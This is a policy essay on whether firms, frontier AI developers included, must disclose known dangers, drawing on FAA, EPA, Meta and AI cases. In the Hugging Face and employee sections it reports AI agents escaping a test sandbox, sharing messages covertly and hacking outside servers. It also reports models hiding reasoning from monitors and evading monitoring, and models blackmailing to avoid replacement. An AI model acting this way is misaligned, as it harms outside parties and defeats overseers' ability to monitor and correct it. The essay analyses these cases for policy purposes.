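After a commercial launch mishap, the launch company usually investigates itself, and the FAA supervises the investigation and approves the final report. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had chosen this arrangement every time it was in charge of an investigation. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when to let a company investigate itself, and had never evaluated how well its process worked. About 12% of the 433 commercial launches from 2000 to January 2023 ended in a mishap, but none killed or seriously injured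 a member of the public.

The public usually sees only a summary of a rocket accident investigation. SpaceX's first full Starship rocket failed in April 2023, and the company destroyed it in flight. The FAA announced that the investigation had found multiple root causes and that SpaceX had to take 63 corrective actions. FAA (2023) described these actions in one sentence, which mentioned a stronger launch pad and changes to prevent leaks and fires. The agency refused to release the report because it contained proprietary and export-controlled information, according to SpaceNews. Debris from Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, apparently damaged a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands. FLYING's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January ‘Mishap’ Investigations* reported that unexpectedly strong vibrations had damaged the propulsion system and that SpaceX had identified 11 corrective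 actions.

Export law gives the FAA a good reason to remove engine details, but not necessarily to withhold every page. A fuller public report is possible. After Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, killing the co-pilot, the NTSB published its findings that the co-pilot had unlocked part of the tail too early and that the spacecraft's builder had failed to plan for such a mistake. The main difference from the Starship cases was that the NTSB investigated.

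### Software, and who receives the reports

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act extended this kind of duty to software and connected devices on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours and send them fuller details within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users, but the authorities can keep technical details confidential while the manufacturer works on a fix. The duty also covers severe security incidents, but not flaws that nobody has exploited.

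| Industry | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | What the public sees | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Evidence of substantial risk | "Immediately" (30 days in guidance), to the EPA | Most health and safety studies | Manufacturing process, mixture proportions, sometimes the chemical's name |
| Cars | Crash with driver assistance or automated driving on | Five days or monthly, to NHTSA | Monthly table of crashes | System version, whether conditions were suitable, written account |
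| Aircraft | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediately, to the NTSB | Full accident report and evidence | Most design data, many voluntary reports |
| Rockets | Mishap | Immediately or within 24 hours, to the FAA | Short summary | The investigation report |
| Software (EU) | Exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, to national and EU authorities | Warning to affected users | Technical details of the flaw |

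Companies in all five industries can generally keep their methods secret, but they must report at least some dangers to an authority. The law usually requires them to tell the authority first, and separate rules decide how much reaches the public, so a duty to report danger often requires much less disclosure than a duty to publish it would.

Reporting dangers only to a regulator can still protect people. The FAA doesn't have to publish anything to stop SpaceX from launching again, and software users are safer if attackers don't learn about a flaw before there is a fix. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator made a good decision. They had no way to judge the EPA's response to more than a thousand chemical warnings while the agency kept those warnings unpublished.

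The value of publication also depends on what people can do with the information. Residents near DuPont's plant could have switched to bottled water if they had known about PFOA. People living under Starship's flight path can't make the rocket safer themselves, but a fuller report would help them judge whether the FAA should allow the next launch.

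## Does the power to affect everyone create a duty to disclose?

Governments make manufacturers report dangers partly because a chemical in the water or a car on the road can hurt people who never bought it. Critics who want AI firms to disclose more use the same reasoning.

1. Frontier AI can seriously harm people who never agreed to use it.
2. The firm that builds a system knows more about those harms than anyone else.
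3. Outsiders can't protect themselves, or make sensible rules, without that knowledge.
4. Anyone who creates a serious danger to others and knows about it owes them a warning.
5. So the firm must disclose what it knows about the danger.

Critics often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. That premise is why a landlord must tell tenants about a collapsing balcony, and few people would reject it. The main disputes are over whether the first three premises are true of AI and how much a warning has to include.

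### Who makes the argument, and what they ask for

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, relies mainly on the third premise. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency*, she asks whether political leaders can make good policies when they know so little about AI. On a podcast by the legal software company Robin AI, she said that the public depends on what technology companies choose to share "at a moment that is good for them".

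Current and former employees of AI companies argued for the second premise in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had substantial private information about their systems' abilities, their safeguards and the level of risk, but only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates concerns about risk from trade secrets that another organisation could use to replicate a system.

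In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a new capability first existing and the public hearing of it. He expects a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) to keep it secret for longer, while using it to build even stronger systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AGI was safe. A mistake could be catastrophic, and even if they judged correctly, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power.

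He would have companies publish their best internal test scores once their models passed certain thresholds, and explain publicly why they believe they aren't endangering anyone. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company uses internally, though the model weights would stay secret. Employees could criticise their company's safety case in public without approval.

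Kokotajlo had already written a more modest proposal with the policy analyst Dean Ball, although the two disagreed about California's failed 2024 AI safety bill. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they asked firms to announce when a model reached a major new capability, but not how they had achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the firm.

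The most demanding version is the *AI 2040 transparency plan* from Kokotajlo's organisation. It would make nearly all AI research public at once, including code and experiments, as part of an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. This would abolish most trade secrets in AI, so it needs a much stronger justification than a duty to announce capabilities does.

### The Hugging Face incident

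In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards that stop customers from using them for hacking.

Some of the AI agents (copies of a model working on their own) got stuck and looked for ways to cheat. They broke out of the sandbox through a flaw in a tool for installing software, and used the same tool as a message board to share discoveries. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, because they suspected it held the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production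 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many already had the answer they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they kept going because they had misjudged how the company would grade them.

The incident partly supports the first premise. It shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not that it can harm millions of them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. Firms publish much of their risk evidence in system cards when they launch a model, so a model that never launches may never get one. Nobody was hurt, though, and the agents obtained only a limited amount of private data.

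The second premise needs a correction. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models. OpenAI had much of the evidence but hadn't connected it. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. A duty to disclose what a firm knows would achieve little if the firm didn't check its own records. OpenAI later found that a monitoring system like the one it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

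Hugging Face's experience gives the third premise mixed support. The company detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. A warning in June might have led it to watch for unusual activity and to search for login details that its users had accidentally made public and that the agents later used. But the company could not have fixed software flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

OpenAI admitted its models' involvement on 21 July in a short account (OpenAI, 2026). The account described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier warning signs. Three days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that many questions remained unanswered. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted AI companies in general to reveal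 more about how they use their models internally.

The full technical report came out on 26 August. OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings and published excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning. It also revealed that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the model more likely to break the rules. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published an independent investigation the same day.

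Defenders of voluntary disclosure can fairly cite this unusually candid account. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic for their disclosures but noted that nothing guarantees the public will hear about the next incident.

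### What employees know about unreleased models

The public also knows little about how unreleased models behave in ordinary testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both firms had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some wanted to stop training new models.

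OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Neither reply, as Mills quoted it, addressed the claim about hidden reasoning. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that both companies were taking specific precautions but had not announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released two new models the week before.

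The employees may be wrong. They spoke anonymously, and Mills gives no test results showing how often the models misled anyone. But outsiders have no better evidence, as we would expect from the second and third premises. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The public would learn more from test results than from employees' impressions, but the firms control most of those results.

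A firm sees far more of its unreleased models' behaviour than anyone else does, but outsiders do learn something about these models. They learned of one through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. In August Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for programming and for producing data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Governments can find some dangers themselves. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

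### Chips, search engines and banks

Defenders of corporate discretion can reply that the same argument would require many other powerful companies to publish their research. Nvidia's chips run much of the world's AI, Google's search engine influences what billions of people read, and banks' software can move markets. None of these companies has to publish its research just because it is powerful.

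But the four premises support a duty to disclose only when a company knows about a danger that others can't see, so power alone isn't enough. The argument mostly doesn't apply to chip makers, because a chip's effects depend on what its buyers do with it, and the buyers usually know more about that than the manufacturer does.

Search engines and banks are more like AI firms, and governments do make them disclose some risks. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and publish reports on both. The US Federal Reserve publishes estimates of how much money each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Neither requires a company to publish its full source code.

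Tech Policy Press' *Democracy in the dark* argues that secrecy can also hurt an industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, few people understood the risk models behind mortgage investments, and the crisis led to reforms that many bankers thought too strict. The crisis had many other causes, though, and more disclosure might not have prevented it. Graham warns in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that even simple disclosure rules are very hard to design in a way that reduces public risks.

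### Where would the duty begin?

"High impact" is too vague for a law. A small company's model might help somebody make a biological weapon, while a large company's might be used mostly to write emails. Rules based on use will miss models that only a firm's own staff use, and rules based on the computing power used in training may miss smaller models that become dangerous as methods improve.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits the Hugging Face case because it would have covered OpenAI whether or not the company planned to release the model. It would still not cover the small company with the dangerous biology model, and lawmakers would have to choose an arbitrary threshold for what counts as large.

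Many good laws have arbitrary thresholds. Nothing important changes when a search engine gains its 45-millionth European user, but the company knows when its duties start. The boundary problem is a good objection to a law that applies to any "powerful" AI without defining the term. It is a weaker objection to the moral argument, because a firm far above any sensible threshold can't excuse its silence by pointing to unclear cases.

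### Uncertain harms and open-ended uses

Drug companies report side effects that patients have already suffered, whereas many of the harms people fear from AI have not happened. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in 2024 that forecasts for the next decade ranged from an effect like that of word processing to systems more capable than people. If a government could require disclosure whenever somebody predicted a disaster, it could make companies disclose almost anything.

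Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* answers that people disagree about catastrophic risks, and that disclosure would help policymakers find out whether stricter rules are needed. This is a good reason to require information that firms can easily provide, such as the results of tests they have already run, but it doesn't justify making a firm reveal a valuable training method because the method might one day matter.

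The claim that AI will escape human control is a prediction, but a finding that a model broke out of its sandbox in a certain number of tests is an observation, and firms can report it without agreeing on what it implies for the future. DuPont's early evidence about PFOA was also inconclusive, and scientists needed it partly to find out how serious the danger was.

Another difficulty is that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. A drug trial tests a treatment for a particular illness, but people use the same AI model for homework, programming and medical questions. Test results also depend on how the model is set up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that giving a model the same instructions and surrounding software as in ChatGPT could make it more than a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. A published figure for the model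 alone could therefore badly overstate or understate the risk.

Firms can deal with part of this problem by publishing the test conditions with the results. They can also test for some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving a supervisor, without knowing how customers will use the model. But no list of tests would cover everything. ExploitGym measured hacking skill, but the most important finding was that the models attacked a company outside the test. AI firms would therefore need to report serious incidents as well as test results, much as carmakers report crashes whatever the cause.

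### Would telling a regulator be enough?

Reporting only to regulators could meet much of the demand for disclosure. The FAA can ground a rocket without publishing the accident report. Similarly, an agency with the power to stop a dangerous test could protect companies like Hugging Face without revealing training methods to competitors.

Kokotajlo's organisation objects that a small group of officials would make the important decisions. If they had to keep the evidence confidential, they might be able to consult only experts employed by the companies they were regulating. Sharing the evidence with rival companies and academics would help, because competitors have a reason to point out reckless behaviour. But rivals might still unite against industry-wide rules.

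METR's experience suggests how hard confidential access can be in practice. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence article by a METR researcher, describes working on a risk assessment of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance that each question was relevant to risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once the group could talk to more people, those people raised many points the group had missed.

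A regulator would have the legal power to demand documents, which METR lacked, and could employ more specialists. METR's problems are therefore reasons to give a regulator broad access and enough staff, but they don't prove that everything must be public.

The better argument for some public disclosure is that legislators and voters decide what rules regulators should enforce. A confidential report can help an agency stop a particular danger, but the public can't use it to judge whether the agency has enough power. To judge that, people need to know roughly what the most capable models can do and how often safeguards fail, but not how to get past those safeguards.

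Broader disclosure would also help competitors. Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing progress would make rivals work faster. He now thinks they are already going about as fast as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. But American start-ups don't have intelligence agencies. If a firm disclosed a high internal score, they could learn which line of research was worth copying and use the result to help raise money for it, even if the firm revealed nothing about its method.

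The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak if nearly all research were public. The figure falls to 47% if auditors publish redacted reports, and to 14% if researchers must stay inside a secure site. These are very rough guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. The plan also counts the weaker incentive to look for new methods as a benefit, which people who want AI development to slow down would welcome but those who want more research would not.

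### When the risk depends on the method

If a firm's power to affect everyone does create a duty to disclose, people outside the firm are entitled to see its evidence about the risks. They are entitled to learn about its methods only when they need that information to judge a risk, because a warning can usually describe a danger without explaining how to build the dangerous product.

Training a model's written reasoning is a good example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and firms monitor this text for signs of cheating. Suppose a monitor finds plans to cheat in 200 of 10,000 test runs. After the firm trains the model with a penalty for writing about cheating, the monitor finds such plans in only ten runs. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to cheat without writing about it. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers found that a model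 trained in a similar way could keep cheating while hiding its intentions.

The second result, ten runs in 10,000, looks like evidence of risk, but nobody can interpret it without knowing about the penalty. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident has the same problem because it relied partly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. The problem may become more serious as models improve. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

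A firm could disclose what people need to know without publishing its training recipe. It could state whether it rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, in roughly how much of the training, and whether it did so on purpose. A competitor would learn little from this about how to build a better model. According to the METR researcher, several companies have already admitted to training on written reasoning by accident. All four companies in METR's assessment also said that their models did not use an architecture that allows reasoning in a form people can't read.

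It is harder to identify every other method that matters for safety. The METR researcher's friend compared the assessment to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, and having to ask the owner about unlocked doors. An outsider can't ask about a relevant detail they don't suspect exists, and the firm may not realise that it is relevant. An independent auditor could examine the whole training process in confidence and publish only the details that people need to judge the risk. For this to work, the auditor would have to decide what to publish, after hearing the firm's objections.

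## Do firms hold back unwelcome findings, and would a duty make them stop looking?

A duty to disclose evidence of danger achieves little if firms would have published that evidence anyway, and it may backfire if they respond by collecting less. Most of what outsiders know about either possibility comes from the case of Meta, which trains AI models but earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. Leaks and lawsuits have exposed a great deal of its research on the people who use those apps.

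### Meta's surveys of teenagers

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave the Wall Street Journal documents showing that the company had studied Instagram's effects on young people for at least three years. One 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. Four months before the leak, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had said research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small".

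Meta replied in 2021 that the newspaper had misread the research. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. For 11 of the study's 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Such surveys are also weak evidence of cause, because they ask people to judge what caused their feelings. A case study in the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* counts 19 internal studies on health among the leaked documents, and notes that several outside research groups had found little evidence of a link between social media and mental health. The leak is therefore better evidence that Meta kept unwelcome findings to itself than that Instagram harms most teenagers.

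### Project Mercury

An experiment can provide stronger evidence of cause than a survey. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran one, code-named Project Mercury, to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Citing a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta, Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, reported that the company had shut the research down after finding that Facebook harmed users' mental health. Reuters, which published the story, later corrected its claim that the research also covered Instagram, but some outlets still carry the first version.

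People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026). Lawyers allege that Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another allegedly asked whether keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. The lawyers also claim that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

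Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He described it as a pilot which showed only that people who already thought Facebook harmed them felt better after quitting. His objection is reasonable, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, unlike patients in a drug trial, who may not know whether they are taking a placebo, and their expectations may affect how they feel. But a flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, and the lawyers allege that Meta called off the work.

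Outside academics ran a larger experiment that year, as part of a project with Meta on the 2020 US election. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election felt slightly better than people who left for only one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for the antidepressants in the FDA's files. Stone's objection applies to this study too, but readers can weigh it because the study is public. Under the project's terms, Meta could not restrict the academics' findings (Meta, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, 2023).

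### Unwelcome findings at AI firms

The evidence about AI firms is thinner, and most of it comes from former employees. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as estimates of the jobs it might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including the economist Tom Cunningham. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

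The team's head reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is best known for managing political and corporate crises. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

OpenAI told Wired that the team did rigorous work on the disruption AI might cause as well as its benefits. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a message to staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems and not only publish research about them. Without seeing a withheld paper, outsiders can't tell whether managers suppressed a sound result or turned down a weak one.

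Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had complained about similar limits when he left in October 2024. His team included a group of economic researchers, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but said the restrictions overall had "become too much". He partly blamed OpenAI's fame, because so many people now examined whatever it published.

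*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from staff at several companies. Its author is confident that frontier firms keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and thinks innocent reasons probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody would think worth a paper, and publishing some of it would help attackers.

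The accounts also conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, responded to a similar claim by saying that OpenAI publishes most of its research on the risk of human extinction, though he added that his experience might be unusual. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such research. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort involved.

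The post's author suggests several less innocent motives. A firm might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its rivals when stricter laws arrive. It might also hide a safeguard it finds too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it. These are mostly reasons to withhold safety *methods*, so we can learn little from them about whether firms hide evidence of danger. A former OpenAI policy researcher made a more relevant remark, that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without also publishing a solution.

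One of OpenAI's disclosures fits that description. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It deserves credit for publishing an uncomfortable figure, but it did so while announcing that it had improved ChatGPT's responses. Google DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish results that made Gemini look bad also suggests that firms consider their reputation when deciding which findings to release.

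### Why firms might disclose without a law

In theory, a firm might voluntarily publish even its bad results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that customers may take a seller's silence as such a bad sign that almost every seller prefers to disclose.

Suppose five firms test their products for safety and score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers know that every firm has a score, and will pay more for a safer product.

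1. If no firm publishes, customers assume that each product has the average score, 60.
2. The firms that scored 100 and 80 can charge more by publishing, so they do.
3. The three silent firms now average 40, so the firm that scored 60 publishes too.
4. The last two average 30, so the firm that scored 40 publishes.
5. Only the firm that scored 20 stays silent, and customers can work out why.

Economists call this process unravelling. For it to work, customers have to know that a firm has a result, notice that the firm hasn't published it and draw the right conclusion. The firm must be able to prove easily that its published result is true. People worried about the danger must also be able to reduce the firm's profits, usually by buying from someone else.

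Unravelling can stop early if outsiders don't know whether a study exists, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose another five firms have never run the safety test, and their products would also score 60 on average. If the firms that scored 20 and 40 keep quiet, the seven silent firms' products average about 51. Customers can't tell the two low-scoring firms from the untested ones, so both do better by staying silent than by publishing. The other three still publish, so customers see only scores of 60 or more. Drug companies could hide failed trials for much the same reason, until registration made public which trials existed.

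Customers may also fail to draw the right conclusion when a firm withholds information. Before US law required nutrition labels in the 1990s, low-fat salad dressings usually had them and many fattier ones did not. If shoppers had understood that a missing label often meant more fat, they would have learned little from compulsory labels. But Alan Mathios found in 2000 that the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels.

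Disclosing a result can even hurt an AI firm more than staying silent. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a test its model Claude had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced, and many news stories presented this as a problem with Claude. The next month Anthropic gave a similar test to 16 models from several developers. Leading models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek also resorted to blackmail in most runs, but most of the bad publicity went to Anthropic, which had looked for the behaviour and published what it found.

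Lawmakers had good reason to suspect that Meta had unpublished research. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that he believed the company had studied Instagram's effects on children. But Meta earns its money from advertisers, who mostly want to reach a large audience, rather than from lawmakers or worried parents. Unravelling is similarly unlikely to reveal the dangers that an AI model poses to people who don't use it.

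### How a duty could discourage research

A law could make firms publish findings they would otherwise withhold. Customers would learn more from each study, but the main drawback is that firms might run fewer studies. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explained why in "Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks" (2012). A firm has to spend money to find out how dangerous its product is. If it can advertise good results and keep bad ones secret, the research is often worth the cost. A duty to publish both makes the research a bigger financial risk.

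Suppose a study costs a firm $4 million and has a 30% chance of finding that its product is harmful. A clean result would earn the firm $10 million in extra sales, and a published bad result would cost it $20 million.

- If the firm can hide a bad result, the study is worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = $3 million on average, so the firm runs it.
- If the firm must publish whatever it finds, the study is worth 3 − 0.3 × 20 = −$3 million, so the firm doesn't run it.

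American law on lead paint creates a similar incentive. Sellers of homes built before 1978 must tell buyers about any lead paint they know of, but they don't have to test for it, so an owner who has never tested often has nothing to report.

The example holds the payoffs fixed, but real customers might respond to a duty to publish. If it made them suspicious of any product without a study, a firm that skipped the research would lose sales too. Customers might also trust a clean result more if they knew the firm would have had to publish a bad one, which would make the study more valuable. Polinsky and Shavell showed only that voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better for society when firms don't have to pay for the harm they cause, even though a duty leads to better use of what firms already know.

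The harm from dropping a study depends on what the firm would have done with a bad result. Users lose something if the firm would have quietly fixed the product, but very little if it would have buried the result and carried on. Some testimony about Meta points towards the second possibility. George Volichenko, a former data scientist there, told a jury in August 2026 that the company had forbidden his team to turn on safety settings for teenagers by default because it feared teenagers would spend less time on the app. Meta says it has made real changes to protect teenagers for more than a decade.

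### Did Meta study harm less after the leak?

No law made Meta publish its research on teenagers, so its behaviour isn't direct evidence of how firms respond to a disclosure duty. But the company learned from the 2021 leak that a bad result might become public anyway, and that risk also affects whether a study is worth running. In the example above, a study the firm hopes to keep secret stops being worthwhile once a bad result has more than a 50% chance of leaking.

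In September 2021 Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). In an email that year he wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. A company that does no such research has none to leak, and Apple had published no embarrassing studies of this kind.

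Meta kept doing research but restricted it. It limited internal discussions of topics such as mental health to the people directly involved, and asked researchers to send sensitive work to company lawyers, according to Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback*. The lawyers sometimes wanted examples of problems removed.

Jason Sattizahn, who researched the safety of Meta's virtual-reality products, was one of six current and former employees who gave Congress documents and sworn statements. In his written answers to the US Senate, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said that lawyers blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results, and had others redesigned to collect less damaging data. He wrote that, with rare exceptions, they edited every report he produced after the leak. A document from Senator Blackburn's office describes guidance that barred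 researchers from asking teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

Meta denied that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects or that they edited results. It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of those studies, and that the number meant little if researchers had to avoid asking about harm. His point is fair, but it doesn't prove his account of the lawyers' motives, because lawyers also have legitimate reasons to review research on children, such as protecting the children's privacy.

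Evidence from a 2026 trial supports part of his account. California and three other states accused Meta of hiding Facebook and Instagram's risks to children. In a July 2023 chat, Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, complained that lawyers had removed figures on teenagers' exposure to suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder content from a presentation to senior executives. "At this point I feel we are purposefully omitting stats", he wrote. The lawyers worried that the executives might later have to testify about the figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). Meta had already collected the data, and the lawyers kept them from the people with the most power to act on them.

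Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents made public in October 2026 show Meta had turned down employees who wanted to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. The documents and testimony make a good case that the company narrowed what its researchers could ask and who could see the answers. They don't show whether it did less research overall, and there is still no public count of its studies of harm before and after 2021.

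Recent court cases have given companies another reason to avoid such research. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury relied heavily on internal documents when it found Meta and YouTube negligent and ordered them to pay $6 million. In August Meta settled with the states for up to $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Facebook had originally hired social scientists partly to show that it took the risks seriously (Vanian 2026, *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). TechDefused reports that some technology companies have since cut their safety research teams, and that experts have warned that OpenAI and Anthropic face a similar choice.

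A Meta analyst gave a more sympathetic reason for secrecy. He told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company should keep its research on users private because outsiders had "misinterpreted and misrepresented" the leaked studies, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The one-in-three figure is an example. But readers saw that slide without context partly because Meta had not published the full study with an explanation.

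### Keeping firms looking

The table shows several ways a law can change the calculation in the same example. Values are averages in millions of dollars. In every row except the first, the firm must publish what it finds.

| Rule or circumstance | Value of running the study | Value of not running it | Does the firm run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm may hide a bad result | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Duty to publish only | −3 | 0 | No |
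| Fine of 5 for not testing | −3 | −5 | Yes |
| Damages of 15 if an untested product proves harmful | −3 | −4.5 | Yes |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of a published bad result from 20 to 8 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| Customers' suspicion costs an untested firm 4 | −3 | −4 | Yes |

The simplest remedy is to require the tests as well as the results. Drug companies can't avoid disclosure by giving up trials, because they need trials to get a drug approved. But a firm that chooses how to run a required test can make it uninformative. Meta's public reports relied on a measure called prevalence, which counted only content that broke its rules. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who testified for the states against the company, said this missed distressing videos that stopped just short of showing a forbidden image. He said his team had found 100 to 400 times as much harm as prevalence captured, though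 the problem he described doesn't depend on the exact figure. A regulator would need a say in what firms measure, and would have to update the tests as AI models changed.

Courts can also make firms pay for harm they should have discovered. The table assumes that a firm pays no damages if it tests its product and warns people of the danger. American product liability law already expects manufacturers to do reasonable testing. In practice, though, a plaintiff may find it easier to show a jury a damning internal study than to prove what a study would have found if the company had run one. DuPont's own blood tests and water samples, for example, became evidence against it. Liability for ignorance works only if courts make not testing at least as expensive as testing and finding a danger.

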